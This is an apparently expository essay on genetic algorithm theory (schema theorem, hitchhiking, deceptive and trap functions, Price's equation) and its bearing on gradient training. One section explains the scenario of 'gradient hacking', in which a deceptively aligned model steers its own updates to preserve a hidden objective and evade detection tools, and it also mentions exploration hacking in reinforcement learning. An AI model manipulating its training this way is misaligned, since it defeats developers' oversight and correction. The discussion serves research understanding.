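# What genetic algorithm research on deception and hitchhiking says about manipulating gradient training

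## Two kinds of search, and what it means to manipulate one

A genetic algorithm is a computer search that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better-scoring ones more often than the rest, and varies the copies. John Holland invented the method in the 1960s and developed it with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. He set out a theory of it in his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Gradient descent, which trains modern neural networks, instead works on a single candidate, a long list of numbers called parameters. It nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the error.

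In both genetic algorithms and gradient training, part of a candidate can survive for reasons other than its own merit. Genetic algorithm researchers have studied this since the 1970s. In 2019, researchers raised the related question of whether a neural network, or part of one, could steer its own training. An older finding applies to this question only if both searches share the property that produced it. Whether they do depends on what each search does in a single step and what information about the candidate it uses.

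### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, works through an example small enough to follow by hand. The population consists of four random strings of eight bits. A string's fitness, the score that determines how often the algorithm copies it, is the number of ones it contains. The average fitness of the four strings is 3.

| String | Bits | Fitness | Expected copies |
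|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00000110 | 2 | 0.67 |
| B | 11101110 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 00100000 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D | 00110100 | 3 | 1 |

The last column follows from fitness-proportionate selection, under which a string's expected number of copies is its fitness divided by the population's average. One way to implement this is to give each string a slice of a roulette wheel in proportion to its fitness and spin once for each parent. In Mitchell's run, the four spins pick B and D as one pair of parents, then B and C as another. A isn't picked, although it has a higher fitness than C, because chance has a large effect with only four spins.

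In the next step, crossover, the two parents in a pair swap everything after a randomly chosen point with probability 0.7. B and D swap after the first bit, which gives 10110100 and 01101110, while B and C happen not to cross and stay unchanged. Finally, mutation flips each bit with probability 0.001. Mitchell supposes two flips, though at that rate four eight-bit strings would average one flip about every thirty generations. One flip turns 10110100 into 10110000, and the other turns the copy of B into 01101110. The new population has fitnesses 3, 5, 1 and 5. Its average has risen from 3 to 3.5, even though the best string is gone.

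The only information the algorithm received about B was its score, 6. Whitley's *A Genetic Algorithm Tutorial* compares such a problem to a black box with a row of control dials and a single output, a value for how well the current settings do. That value doesn't show which bits produced it. B's fourth bit is a 0 and contributes nothing, yet five ones carried it into both of the strings that now score 5. The last bit is a bigger problem, because all four original strings end in 0. Crossover can never produce a string that ends in 1, so the search needs a mutation.

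The number of copies also depends on how the other strings score. A string that scores 3 can expect one copy in a population that averages 3, but only half a copy in one that averages 6. Whitley therefore distinguishes a string's evaluation, which doesn't depend on the other strings, from its fitness, which is always relative to them.

### Schemata and building blocks

Holland described parts of strings with templates called schemas. A schema is a row of 1s, 0s and asterisks in which an asterisk matches either bit, so 1\*\*\*\*1 stands for every six-bit string that begins and ends with 1. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, gives the two standard measurements. A schema's order is its number of fixed positions, and its defining length is the distance between the outermost ones. Both 1\*\*\*\*1 and 11\*\*\*\* have order 2, but their defining lengths are 5 and 1. Crossover can separate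 two fixed bits only by cutting between them. All five possible cuts fall between the fixed bits of 1\*\*\*\*1, but only one falls between those of 11\*\*\*\*. Linkage is the tendency of two parts to be inherited together, and under one-point crossover it depends mostly on how close they are.

An eight-bit string matches 256 of the 6,561 possible schemata, or templates, so scoring it gives a little evidence about all 256 at once, though that evidence can be poor. A schema's fitness is the average score of every string that matches it. For Mitchell's ones-counting score, that average is 4.5 for strings beginning with 1 and 3.5 for strings beginning with 0. In the starting population, however, B is the only string that begins with 1, and it scores 6, while the other three average 2. The sample shows a gap of 4 instead of the true gap of 1 because the first bit gets credit for the effect of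 the other bits.

A building block is a short schema of low order and above-average fitness. The building-block hypothesis, which Mitchell credits to Holland and David Goldberg, holds that a genetic algorithm works by finding these blocks and recombining them into longer, fitter schemata. It goes further than Holland's schema theorem, which gives a lower bound on the expected number of copies of a schema in the next generation but does not cover how blocks combine. The hypothesis has not been established. Thornton (1999), in *The Building Block Fallacy*, argued that it is hard to reconcile with the theorem, because blocks grow longer as they combine and crossover cuts long blocks more often. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, still described its validity as controversial.

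The dispute is about how much of the algorithm's success building blocks explain. Both sides can agree that a schema may persist or spread as a unit. The term "embedded subsolution" covers any part of a candidate that can do so, whether a schema, a program fragment or a subnetwork of a neural network.

### One step down a slope

Now take a model with just two parameters, *a* and *b*, whose output is their product, and suppose that the correct output is 6. A natural loss, or measure of error, is L = (ab − 6)². At a = 1 and b = 2 the output is 2 and the loss is 16. Calculus gives a slope for each parameter:

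∂L/∂a = 2(ab − 6)b = −16

∂L/∂b = 2(ab − 6)a = −8

Both slopes are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss, and raising *a* lowers it twice as fast. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, *a* moves to 1.8 and *b* to 2.4. The output becomes 4.32 and the loss falls to about 2.8. Training a real network uses the same arithmetic, but with billions of parameters and a loss averaged over many examples.

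This search gets far more information about its candidate than a genetic algorithm does, because it has a separate slope for every parameter, while the genetic algorithm has one score for the whole string. If we added a third parameter with no effect on the output, its slope would be exactly zero, so it would not change however much the other parameters improved the result. B's fourth bit had no score of its own, so whether it was copied depended on the score of the whole string.

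Each slope holds only at the current parameter values, though, and the slope on one parameter depends on the values of the others. If training starts instead from *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the output is 0 and the error is large, but the slope on *a* is zero because changing *a* makes no difference while *b* is zero. For that step, *b* shields *a* from training completely. But the slope on *b* is −12, so the same step moves *b* to 0.6, and from then on *a* moves too.

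### One step of policy-gradient reinforcement learning

In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the model samples an output, the output receives a reward, and training makes the sampled actions more or less likely according to that reward. Suppose a model makes two yes-or-no choices in a row. A parameter *a* sets the probability of yes at the first choice and *b* sets it at the second, each through the logistic function. Both start at 0, which gives a 50% chance of yes. The reward is 1 if the first choice is yes and 0 if it is no, regardless of the second choice.

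The model samples yes, yes, and receives a reward of 1. The update changes each parameter by the learning rate times the reward times the slope of the log-probability of the sampled sequence. That slope is 0.5 for both parameters. With a learning rate of 1, both parameters rise to 0.5, and the probability of yes rises to about 62% at both choices, even though only one yes helped earn the reward.

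The effect on *b* cancels out on average, because the model also earns the reward when it samples yes and then no, and that update pushes *b* down. Over all the sequences a given policy might produce, the expected push on *b* is zero and the expected push on *a* is positive, so *b* drifts randomly while *a* rises. This requires the two choices to have separate parameters. If they shared one, every push towards the useful yes would also make the useless yes more likely.

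The method combines features of the other two searches. It has one reward for a whole sequence of actions, as a genetic algorithm has one score for a whole string. It also has a slope for every parameter, but the slopes show how to make the sampled sequence more likely, not which action in it led to the reward. Many versions first subtract the average reward of other samples, so an output is reinforced only if it scores above that average, much as a string in a genetic algorithm spreads only if it scores better than other strings.

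### Gradient hacking

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave purposeful interference with training the name "gradient hacking". In *Gradient hacking*, Hubinger (2019) applied the term to a deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer that might "purposefully act in ways which cause gradient descent to update it" in some particular way. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. It is deceptively aligned if it does well in training only to protect an objective other than the one its developers are training for.

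Hubinger gave two reasons why a model might do this. The simpler one is that training could otherwise change the model's objective, and a model that pursues that objective has a reason to prevent the change. He presented the second as a story. Developers have tools that can detect deceptive reasoning inside a model, but the tools take a lot of resources to run, so the developers plan to use them only once, after training. A model with this information could try to steer its own updates so that the finished version behaved in the same harmful way out of fixed habit, with no deceptive reasoning left to detect. Hubinger's remedy for this case was to run the tools throughout training, which requires making them less resource-intensive.

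The model would influence training through its outputs, since the loss depends on them and the slopes depend on the loss. It would not need to write to its own weights, which Hubinger considered ordinary hacking. Gradient descent uses only the slopes at the current point, so the model need not move the minima of the loss; a ridge in the right place is enough. He proposed a check, built into the model, that makes it fail badly if its objective has changed. Each slope measures the effect of changing one parameter with the others held fixed, so any change to the objective would appear to raise the loss, and descent would leave the objective unchanged. Readers immediately disputed whether descent would also leave the check unchanged. The essay offers a scenario and an argument for it, but no trained model that does any of this.

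Reinforcement learning gives a model another way to influence its training. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples someone else supplied, the training distribution is fixed, as *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) points out. But in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, and an action it never samples can never earn a reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) therefore uses a separate term for a model that influences training through what it samples, and reserves "gradient hacking" for direct manipulation of the loss landscape.

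### Misled, carried along, or steering

In research on genetic algorithms, "deceptive" describes a function, not an agent. Goldberg introduced the term in 1987. In the extreme case that Mitchell describes, every schema whose fixed bits are all ones beats its direct competitors, except the complete string of ones, which loses to the string of all zeros, the best string. Comparisons between schemas that leave some bits open therefore favor the wrong bits. Deb, Horn and Goldberg (1993), in *Multimodal Deceptive Functions*, deliberately built such functions as hard problems for search algorithms. Such a function is fixed before the search begins, and any purpose behind it is the researcher's.

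Hitchhiking is the spread of a useless or harmful part because it sits in the same candidate as a useful one. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest saw zeros spread through a population because they shared a string with a valuable run of ones. The zero in B's fourth position is a small example. A hitchhiker has no effect on the search procedure, which treats it like any other bit in that position.

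In the strict sense, a part manipulates the search only when it changes how the search treats that part. For example, Whitley describes an encoding in which each bit carries a tag with its true position, so the bits can sit in any order and still decode to the same string. He lists the nine bits of 010010110 in the order 9, 6, 2, 7, 5, 8, 3, 1, 4. If the four ones form a building block, they stretch from position 2 to position 8 in the normal order, and six of the eight possible cuts fall between them. In the tagged order they sit side by side, and only three cuts do. Both versions have the same score, but a random cut is half as likely to fall inside the block in the second. (Whitley also raises the further problem of how best to cross two tagged strings.) The arrangement improves its own chances of survival without any plan, just as the zero value of *b* in the two-parameter model switched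 off the slope on *a* without one.

"Training manipulation" here means any such influence that the thing being trained has on how training changes it, whether or not the influence is intended. Gradient hacking is the purposeful case. One commenter on Hubinger's essay wanted to extend "gradient hacking" to networks that have no inner optimizer but happen to fail whenever training would favour a competitor, and compared them to cancer. The narrower usage keeps evidence of influence from being mistaken for evidence of purpose.

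The two may be difficult to tell apart in practice, because a model that protects its objective on purpose and a model that happens to have the same slopes would look alike to anyone who watched only the training run. A reviewer of the essay replied to this objection that the difference is whether the model's internal computation contains something recognizable as an attempt to steer. The reviewer added that developers who found such an attempt would also learn what else the model might do.

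## Mathematical analysis of how genetic algorithms keep or break partial solutions

In Whitley's tagged encoding, rearranging the bits halved the risk that crossover would cut a building block, without changing the string's score. Holland's schema theorem shows how much this protection helps, because its lower bound combines the effects of selection, crossover and mutation.

### Deriving the schema theorem

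Let m(H,t) be the number of strings in generation t that match a schema H, f(H,t) their average score, and f_mean the average score of the whole population. Suppose three strings match H and score 5, 6 and 7, in a population that averages 4. Under fitness-proportionate selection, the three together can expect 5/4 + 6/4 + 7/4 = 4.5 copies. Multiplying the three strings by their average score of 6 and dividing by 4 gives the same figure. Stillwell (2001), in *Studies in Evolutionary Algorithms*, proves that the two calculations always agree. After selection alone, then:

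expected copies of H = m(H,t) · f(H,t) / f_mean

The algorithm scores only whole strings, but the number of strings that match H changes as if it had scored H directly.

Crossover can then break some of these copies. A string of length L has L − 1 places to cut, and a schema of defining length d contains d of them. If crossover happens with probability p_c, a cut falls inside the schema with probability p_c · d/(L − 1). The derivation assumes the worst case, in which every such cut destroys the schema and crossover never creates a new copy of it.

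Mutation leaves all the fixed bits alone with probability (1 − p_m)^o, where o is the schema's order and p_m is the mutation rate per bit. That probability is at least 1 − o · p_m. Multiplying the two chances of survival and dropping a small positive term gives the theorem:

expected m(H,t+1) ≥ m(H,t) · f(H,t)/f_mean · [1 − p_c · d/(L − 1) − o · p_m]

The expression in square brackets is the lowest possible chance that a copy comes through intact. Breaking a partial solution is called schema disruption.

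### What survival is worth

This example compares a block of eight adjacent bits with a pair of bits at opposite ends of a 64-bit string, using a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.005.

| | Eight adjacent bits | Two bits at opposite ends |
|---|---|---|
| Defining length | 7 | 63 |
| Order | 8 | 2 |
| Greatest loss to crossover | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Greatest loss to mutation | 0.04 | 0.01 |
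| Chance of survival, at least | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Fitness at which growth is certain, in expectation | above 1.13 times the mean | above about 3.4 times the mean |

If both schemata score 1.5 times the mean, the theorem guarantees at least 1.32 expected copies of the block for each current copy, but only 0.44 of the pair. The pair's figure is lower because crossover can cut it at 63 places, which far outweighs the advantage of having fewer bits for mutation to hit.

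The ranking depends on the operator as well as on the schema. Uniform crossover picks each bit from either parent at random, so the distance between a schema's bits doesn't affect its chance of disruption. Whitley gives the worst-case chance as 1 − (1/2)^(o−1), which is 0.5 for two bits and 0.99 for eight. With the other settings unchanged, the pair now survives with probability at least 0.64 and the block with only 0.27. This reverses their earlier ranking, although the block's bits and score are the same.

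How much a schema spreads therefore depends on both its score and how well it survives copying. Survival affects which schemas spread only if copying damages some more than others.

### Why a lower bound was not enough

The schema theorem gives a lower bound on a schema's expected growth, but readers have sometimes treated that bound as a prediction. Thornton considered 100-bit strings whose scores run from 80 to 120 around a mean of 100. He concluded that an above-average schema spanning more than about a fifth of the string would receive fewer and fewer copies. That doesn't follow from the theorem, which merely fails to guarantee that such a schema will grow.

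The lower bound can be far below the true figure because many cuts inside a schema don't destroy it. Whitley's example is the schema 11\*\*\*\*\*. If 1110101 and 1000000 swap everything after the first bit, one offspring still begins with 11 because both parents have the same first bit. If 1000000 and 0100000 swap at the same point, they produce 1100000, a new copy of a schema that neither parent had. The derivation counts the first case as a loss and leaves out the second.

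Another difficulty is that f(H,t) is the average score of the matching strings in the current population, and selection changes the mix of those strings. Stillwell works out the change for selection alone. If a schema starts with two matching strings that score 1 and 3, its average is 2. A generation later, the better string has three times as many expected copies as the other, so the average is 2.5. After another generation it is 2.8, and it continues toward 3, the score of the schema's best member. Applying the theorem repeatedly with a fixed value of f(H) therefore soon gives poor predictions.

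Finally, the schema theorem concerns the expected number of strings that contain a schema, and the actual number can fall below it by chance. This matters most when only one or two strings contain a new schema.

### Exact schema theorems

Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, replaced the inequality with an equation that includes the copies crossover creates. Let P(H) be the share of strings that match H after selection but before crossover. Each cut inside H divides it into a left part and a right part, with shares P(left) and P(right). Leaving mutation aside, the expected share in the next generation is:

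P(H) − p_c/(L − 1) · Σ [P(H) − P(left) · P(right)]

The sum runs over the d cuts inside the schema. P(H) stands for the copies that crossover can break, and the product is the chance of drawing two parents that supply the two parts.

For the pair of bits at opposite ends of a 64-bit string, suppose that each bit is 1 in half of the strings. The result then depends on how often the two 1s already occur together:

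| Share with both 1s after selection | Lower bound | Exact share after crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 20.5% |
| 25% | 7.5% | 25% |
| 40% | 12% | 29.5% |

When the pair's share is 25%, the bits are independent, and crossover creates exactly as many copies of the pair as it breaks. When the share is 10%, most of the 1s are in separate strings, and crossover doubles the share by bringing them together. If the bits were adjacent, the share would rise only from 10% to about 10.2%, because crossover would seldom cut between them.

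This led Stephens and Waelbroeck to reject a general preference for short schemata. Where crossover creates more copies than it breaks, a long schema gains more than a short one. *Schemata as Building Blocks*, by Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, adds numerical evidence for this, including on problems where the bits interact. The older conclusion still holds for a useful combination that has just appeared. If one string in a thousand has both 1s and no other string has either, the product in the equation is one in a million, and the loss is almost the full 70%. The same imbalance arises in a deceptive function, where selection favors the whole schema but not its parts.

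Stephens and Waelbroeck also defined a schema's effective fitness, the fitness it would need for selection alone to produce its actual expected growth. In one of their examples, two bits at opposite ends of a string score 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. Selection removes every mismatched pair, but when every mating includes crossover, matched pairs produce new mismatched ones, and half of the population ends up scoring 0.

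In another example, there is no crossover and mutation changes one bit at a time. The strings 11, 10 and 01 score 2, and 00 scores 1. If all four strings start out equally common, 11 is the most common after one generation, even though 10 and 01 have the same score. Both strings one mutation away from 11 score 2, so 11 gains as many copies by mutation as it loses. But 10 and 01 are each one mutation away from 00, and they lose more copies to it than they get back. Researchers have used effective fitness to analyze programs that evolve protection against crossover.

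*Some Exact Results from a Coarse Grained Formulation of Genetic Dynamics* (Stephens) later extended the equations to any selection scheme and a general form of crossover. *Exact Schema Theory for Genetic Programming and Variable-Length Genetic Algorithms* (Poli, 2001) extended them to strings of varying length and to genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs. To account for chance, *Recursive Conditional Schema Theorem, Convergence and Population Sizing in Genetic Algorithms* (Poli) derived versions without expected values, which give a known probability that a schema's number of copies will exceed a chosen threshold in the next generation.

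Experiments have not shown the steady growth in building blocks that the original schema theorem seemed to predict. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, describes a study in which Poli and Langdon recorded every schema and its fitness in a population of evolving programs. The building blocks rose and fell in number instead of multiplying exponentially. Poli and Langdon suggested that chance in a small population might be the reason, so the result is weak evidence against building blocks in larger populations.

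### Price's equation

Schemata are only one kind of trait that a population can gain or lose. In 1970 George Price published an equation that covers any measurable trait:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w_mean + E(w · Δz)/w_mean

Here z is a parent's trait value, w is its fitness, and Δz is its offspring's average trait value minus its own. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when fitter parents tend to have more of the trait, and E is the average over parents. The first term is the effect of selection. The second, the transmission term, covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation and crossover.

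Mitchell's four strings, which score 2, 6, 1 and 3, make a convenient test. Suppose we add a ninth bit that doesn't affect the score and set it to 1 only in B, the string that scores 6. The average of w · z, the score times the ninth bit, is 6/4 = 1.5. The product of their averages is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the covariance is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Dividing by the mean score of 3 gives 0.25, so the expected share of strings with the ninth bit set to 1 rises from 25% to 50% in one generation. Crossover doesn't change this, because one of the two offspring always receives the bit.

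This rise occurs even though the bit itself does not improve fitness. The covariance measures any association between a trait and fitness, whatever the cause, so the equation needs no separate term for hitchhiking.

Now let the trait be a 1 at both ends of the nine-bit string, which again only B has. The selection term is the same, but crossover now breaks the pair of 1s unless B's mate is another copy of B, as half are expected to be. With a crossover rate of 0.7, 35% of B's copies lose the pair, so the transmission term falls from zero to −0.175 and the share rises only to 32.5%. The exact schema equation gives the same figure, whereas Holland's bound guarantees only 15%.

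Biologists disagree about how much the Price equation explains. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, quotes Nowak and Highfield's complaint that it is the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Frank accepts that it is an identity, true of any two populations linked by descent, but argues that it is useful because it separates selection from everything else. It is general enough to be useful beyond genetic algorithms, and similar equations describe some kinds of neural network training, but we can't use an identity to show that a search will succeed.

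### Why growing schemata do not show that a search works

Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, used Price's equation to examine what the schema theorem had contributed to explaining genetic algorithms. If a trait equals 1 for strings that match a schema H and 0 for all others, its average is the schema's share of the population. Bounding the transmission losses then gives Holland's theorem as a special case.

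Altenberg then chose a different trait, which is 1 if a string's fitness exceeds some threshold and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of the population above that threshold, a much more direct measure of the search's success. The equation for this trait has a different covariance term, between the parents' fitness and the proportion of their offspring that exceed the threshold. This covariance can be zero even when a schema's covariance with fitness is positive.

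His example is a needle in a haystack, where one string has high fitness and all the others share the same low fitness. If the population already contains the needle, selection multiplies it, so short schemata that match it spread, as the theorem predicts. But when crossover joins part of the needle to part of another string, the result is usually another low-fitness string. It matches some of the spreading schemata but is no more likely than any other string to have high fitness. Altenberg also cites Nicholas Radcliffe's observation that the theorem holds even if the encoding assigns strings to solutions at random, in which case no search could be expected to beat random guessing.

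For a genetic algorithm to beat random search, its offspring must exceed the fitness threshold more often than random strings do. Altenberg divides this advantage into the average advantage of offspring when parents breed without selection and the extra advantage from selecting fitter parents. Both depend on how well the encoding and the operators suit the problem. In the extreme case where every child's fitness is exactly the average of its parents' fitnesses, parent and offspring fitness are perfectly correlated, but no child can be fitter than the best string in the first generation.

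This general result doesn't involve schemata, but they appear when the operator is crossover. The relevant schemata come in complementary pairs, one for each side of a cut. For eight-bit strings under one-point crossover, Altenberg counts 508 of them, out of 6,561 possible schemata. The search improves if parents with fit complementary pieces tend to produce highly fit offspring. This restates the building-block hypothesis as a condition that researchers can check on a given problem.

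Altenberg's argument shows that part of a solution can spread through a population without making better solutions more likely. It does not show that genetic algorithms perform badly, or that schemata are useless for studying them.

### What the theory can show about long runs

If a population is so large that chance plays no role, the exact equations can in principle predict how it changes over any number of generations. But a schema's fitness depends on the mixture of whole strings that contain it, so in general the calculation has to track every possible string. A 64-bit problem has about 18 billion billion of them, and Whitley puts the practical limit for one such model at about 15 bits.

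Simple cases allow long-run results. If every string has the same fitness, each bit keeps its original frequency in expectation, and crossover gradually removes any association between bits. With the settings of the 64-bit example, two bits at opposite ends lose 70% of their association in one generation. Two adjacent bits lose about 1.1% per generation, so half of their association remains after 62 generations. A useless bit next to a useful one can therefore stay with it for a long time.

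Holland's bound gives less information as a population improves. Suppose that the score of a 64-bit string is its number of ones. For a block of eight adjacent bits, the bound guarantees growth only when the strings containing the block average at least 1.13 times the population's mean score. Once that mean reaches 57, even the perfect string scores only 1.12 times the mean, so the bound no longer guarantees growth for any such block, although some may still be spreading.

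Most proofs about complete runs come from another field, runtime analysis, which estimates how long a specified algorithm takes to solve a specified problem. *On the Analysis of the Simple Genetic Algorithm* proves that, if the population is small enough, the standard algorithm with crossover almost certainly needs exponential time to find the string of all ones under this same score. The proof covers populations up to slightly below the eighth root of the string length, which is fewer than 10 strings for a problem of 100 million bits.

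The time bound is also weaker than the word "exponential" suggests. *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) gives it as 2^(n^c) for strings of n bits, with c no greater than 1/80. At 100 million bits, the bound is at most about 2.4. The proof shows how the running time grows as problems become enormous, but the bound is too low to be useful at ordinary sizes.

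Other variants do better. Oliveto, Sudholt and Witt (2022), in *Tight bounds on the expected runtime*, report earlier proofs that crossover speeds up steady-state genetic algorithms, which replace individual strings instead of whole generations. Those proofs cover both the ones-counting score and a function with a local peak that can trap a search. Runtime results like these describe how long a whole algorithm takes on a particular function, not which schemata spread or disappear along the way.

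## Mathematical analysis of functions that mislead genetic algorithms

When Goldberg introduced the idea of deception in 1987, he looked for the smallest function whose short schemata point away from the best string. Such a function needs two bits, and Goldberg called it the minimal deceptive problem. A one-bit function can't be deceptive, because the better of the bit's two values is the best string.

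### The minimal deceptive problem

Let 11 be the best of the four two-bit strings. The function is deceptive if strings that begin with 0 nevertheless score more on average than strings that begin with 1:

f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11)

The second bit can't mislead at the same time. That would require f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11), and adding the two conditions gives f(00) > f(11), which contradicts the choice of 11 as the best string. The condition also makes 10 the worst string. Only the order of 00 and 01 remains open, and Goldberg used it to distinguish two types:

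| | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Score of 01 | 9 | 8 |
| Score of 00 | 8 | 9 |
| Score of 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Average of 0\* | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Average of 1\* | 7 | 7 |

To Goldberg's surprise, a genetic algorithm usually finds 11 anyway. In a Type I problem, a very large population that contains all four strings always finds it. In this example, strings that end in 1 score at least 9 and strings that end in 0 score at most 8, so the second bit moves to 1 whatever happens to the first. Once only 01 and 11 remain, 11 replaces 01 because it scores higher.

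In a Type II problem, the result depends on the starting population. Suppose crossover cuts between the two bits in 70% of matings, as in the earlier 64-bit example. If all four strings start equally common, the share that begins with 1 falls from 50% to 42% in three generations, as expected from the averages. But by then selection has removed many copies of 10, the worst string, so the remaining strings that begin with 1 average 8.42, against 8.34 for those that begin with 0. The share that begins with 1 then rises again, and 11 takes over. If 00 instead makes up 70% of the starting population and the other strings 10% each, most copies of 11 mate with 00 and break up, and the population converges on 00.

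Closer linkage would prevent this. When nearly every string is 00, selection gives a rare 11 an expected 10/9 copies per generation, so 11 spreads if crossover destroys fewer than 10% of those copies. For two adjacent bits in a 64-bit string, crossover destroys about 1%.

### Trap functions

In a fully deceptive function, the extreme case Mitchell describes, schema comparisons favor the wrong bits until every bit is fixed. *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms* (Liepins and Vose, 1991) defines this using the complement of the best string, which has every bit flipped. Among schemata that fix the same positions and leave at least one open, the schema containing the complement must have the highest average. No other string could replace the complement in this definition, because it would share at least one bit with the best string, and the one-bit schema for that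 bit would favor the correct value.

Trap functions are the standard examples of functions that mislead genetic algorithms. David Ackley introduced them in 1987, and Deb and Goldberg later analyzed them. A trap's score depends only on u, the number of ones in the string. The score falls as u rises, then climbs to its highest value when every bit is one. *Working Principles of Model-Based Genetic Algorithms in PAC Framework* (Yu, Chang and Chen, 2025) uses a four-bit version that scores 3 − u for fewer than four ones and 4 for 1111.

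Of the eight strings that begin with 1, one contains a single 1, three contain two, three contain three and one contains four. Their average is (2 + 3 + 0 + 4)/8 = 1.125. The other averages follow in the same way:

| Bits fixed | All zeros | All ones |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0\*\*\*: 1.5 | 1\*\*\*: 1.125 |
| Two | 00\*\*: 2 | 11\*\*: 1.25 |
| Three | 000\*: 2.5 | 111\*: 2 |
| Four | 0000: 3 | 1111: 4 |

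Schemata that mix zeros and ones never beat the all-zero schema either. Since the positions of the fixed bits don't matter, all 14 ways of fixing one, two or three bits favor zeros.

This works only if 1111 is not too much better than 0000. If 1111 scored more than 5, 111\* would average more than 2.5, which is higher than the average for 000\*. A condition given by Deb and colleagues implies the same limit. A score above 5 would end the full deception, but it would not make 1111 easier to reach, because all the strings one bit away from it would still score 0.

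### Building deceptive functions with Walsh analysis

Walsh analysis rewrites a score as a sum of contributions from single bits, pairs, triples and larger sets. Each set has a coefficient, which a string adds if it has an even number of 1s in that set and subtracts if it has an odd number. For the four-bit trap, all sets of the same size have the same coefficient:

| Bits in set | Number of sets | Coefficient | Total for 0000 | Total for 1111 |
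|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.1875 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.3125 | 1.875 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.3125 | −1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| Sum | | | 3 | 4 |

A schema's average includes only the coefficients of sets that lie entirely within its fixed bits. The others cancel, because half of the matching strings add them and half subtract them. The average of 0\*\*\*, for example, is 1.3125 + 0.1875 = 1.5. The triples' coefficients put 1111 above 0000 but don't affect the average of any schema that fixes only one or two bits.

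Albert Bethke used this in his doctoral dissertation to design deceptive functions. As Liepins and Vose describe his construction, each individual bit has a coefficient of 1, every set of d + 1 bits has the same negative coefficient, and all other coefficients are zero. The average fitness of a schema that fixes d or fewer bits then depends only on the single-bit terms, which favor zeros. If d is even, every negative coefficient is subtracted in the fitness of the all-ones string, which raises its fitness. If the negative coefficient is large enough in magnitude, all ones becomes the best string.

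Goldberg's two-part 1989 paper, *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions*, made Bethke's method easier to use. The second part extended the method to the schema disruption that different operators cause. Liepins and Vose credit Goldberg with the first fully deceptive function, which is defined on three bits.

### Many traps in one string

A computer can solve a four-bit trap by trying all 16 strings. Researchers make a hard problem by joining several traps and adding their scores. Ten traps make a 40-bit string with about a trillion possible settings. The string of all ones scores 40 and the string of all zeros scores 30.

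The difficulty for a genetic algorithm depends on linkage. If crossover never separated the four bits of a trap, the 16 possible blocks would compete as wholes, and 1111 would win because it scores highest. Now suppose that the bits lie far apart and crossover mixes them so thoroughly that they become independent. If a share p of the population has a 1 at each of the four positions, the trap's average contribution is:

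with a 0 at a given position: 3 − 3p

with a 1 at that position: 2 − 3p + 5p³

The 1 does better only if p³ is greater than 1/5, which means that p must exceed about 58%. A random population starts at 50%, so each trap moves toward 0000. (The same comparison sets the direction of the slope if a gradient method trains the probability of each bit directly.)

Real genetic algorithms lie between these extremes. In *Messy Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg, Korb and Deb tested a standard genetic algorithm on a 30-bit problem built from three-bit deceptive functions. It got about three-quarters of the positions wrong when the bits were in a random order, and all of them wrong when the order was the worst possible. Mitchell and colleagues found that hitchhiking can also be a serious bottleneck.

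### Do averages over all strings predict the search?

Das and Whitley (1991) argued for the strong claim in their title, *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. If the best string's bit has the higher average score at every position, a search could find that string by sampling some strings, comparing the average scores of 0 and 1 at each position, and combining the winning bits. It would not need crossover, so the problem would be a poor test of a genetic algorithm.

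In *Deception Considered Harmful*, Grefenstette (1992) objected to defining deception by averages over all possible strings, because selection responds to averages over the strings in the current population. According to Stillwell, Grefenstette found that much of the theory implicitly assumes that a genetic algorithm converges, in any small group of nearby positions, on the schema with the best average over all strings. He called this assumption the static building block hypothesis. The Type II example violates it, because its averages changed order after three generations.

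One of Grefenstette's counterexamples has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1 and each encoded in ten bits. The score is:

x₁² + 10x₂² if x₂ is below 0.995

2(1 − x₁)² + 10x₂² otherwise

The best string has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. But in more than 99% of strings, x₂ is below 0.995, and a larger x₁ gives a higher score. Over all strings, those with a 1 in the leading bit of x₁ score about 0.5 higher on average than those with a 0, and every schema comparison within the ten bits of x₁ favors ones. Grefenstette nevertheless reported that a standard genetic algorithm had no trouble with the problem. The score gives x₂ ten times as much weight as x₁, so the population first converges on values of x₂ near 1. Once x₂ passes 0.995, strings with a 0 in the leading bit of x₁ score about 1 higher on average than those with a 1, and the population moves toward the best string.

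Grefenstette also constructed the opposite case, a function that counts as easy but that genetic algorithms fail on. Each ten-bit string encodes a number x between 0 and 1 and scores x², except that x = 0 scores 2,048. That score is so large that every schema containing x = 0 has a higher average score than its competitors, which makes the function "fully easy" by Liepins and Vose's definition. But a random population of 100 strings misses x = 0 about 91% of the time, and among the other strings, larger values of x score higher.

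This case also limits Das and Whitley's argument, because a search has to estimate the one-bit averages from a practical number of samples. Grefenstette's two functions show that deception, defined by averages over all strings, is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a problem hard for a genetic algorithm. He built both functions to show this, so they don't indicate how often such averages mislead on practical problems.

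### Learning which bits belong together

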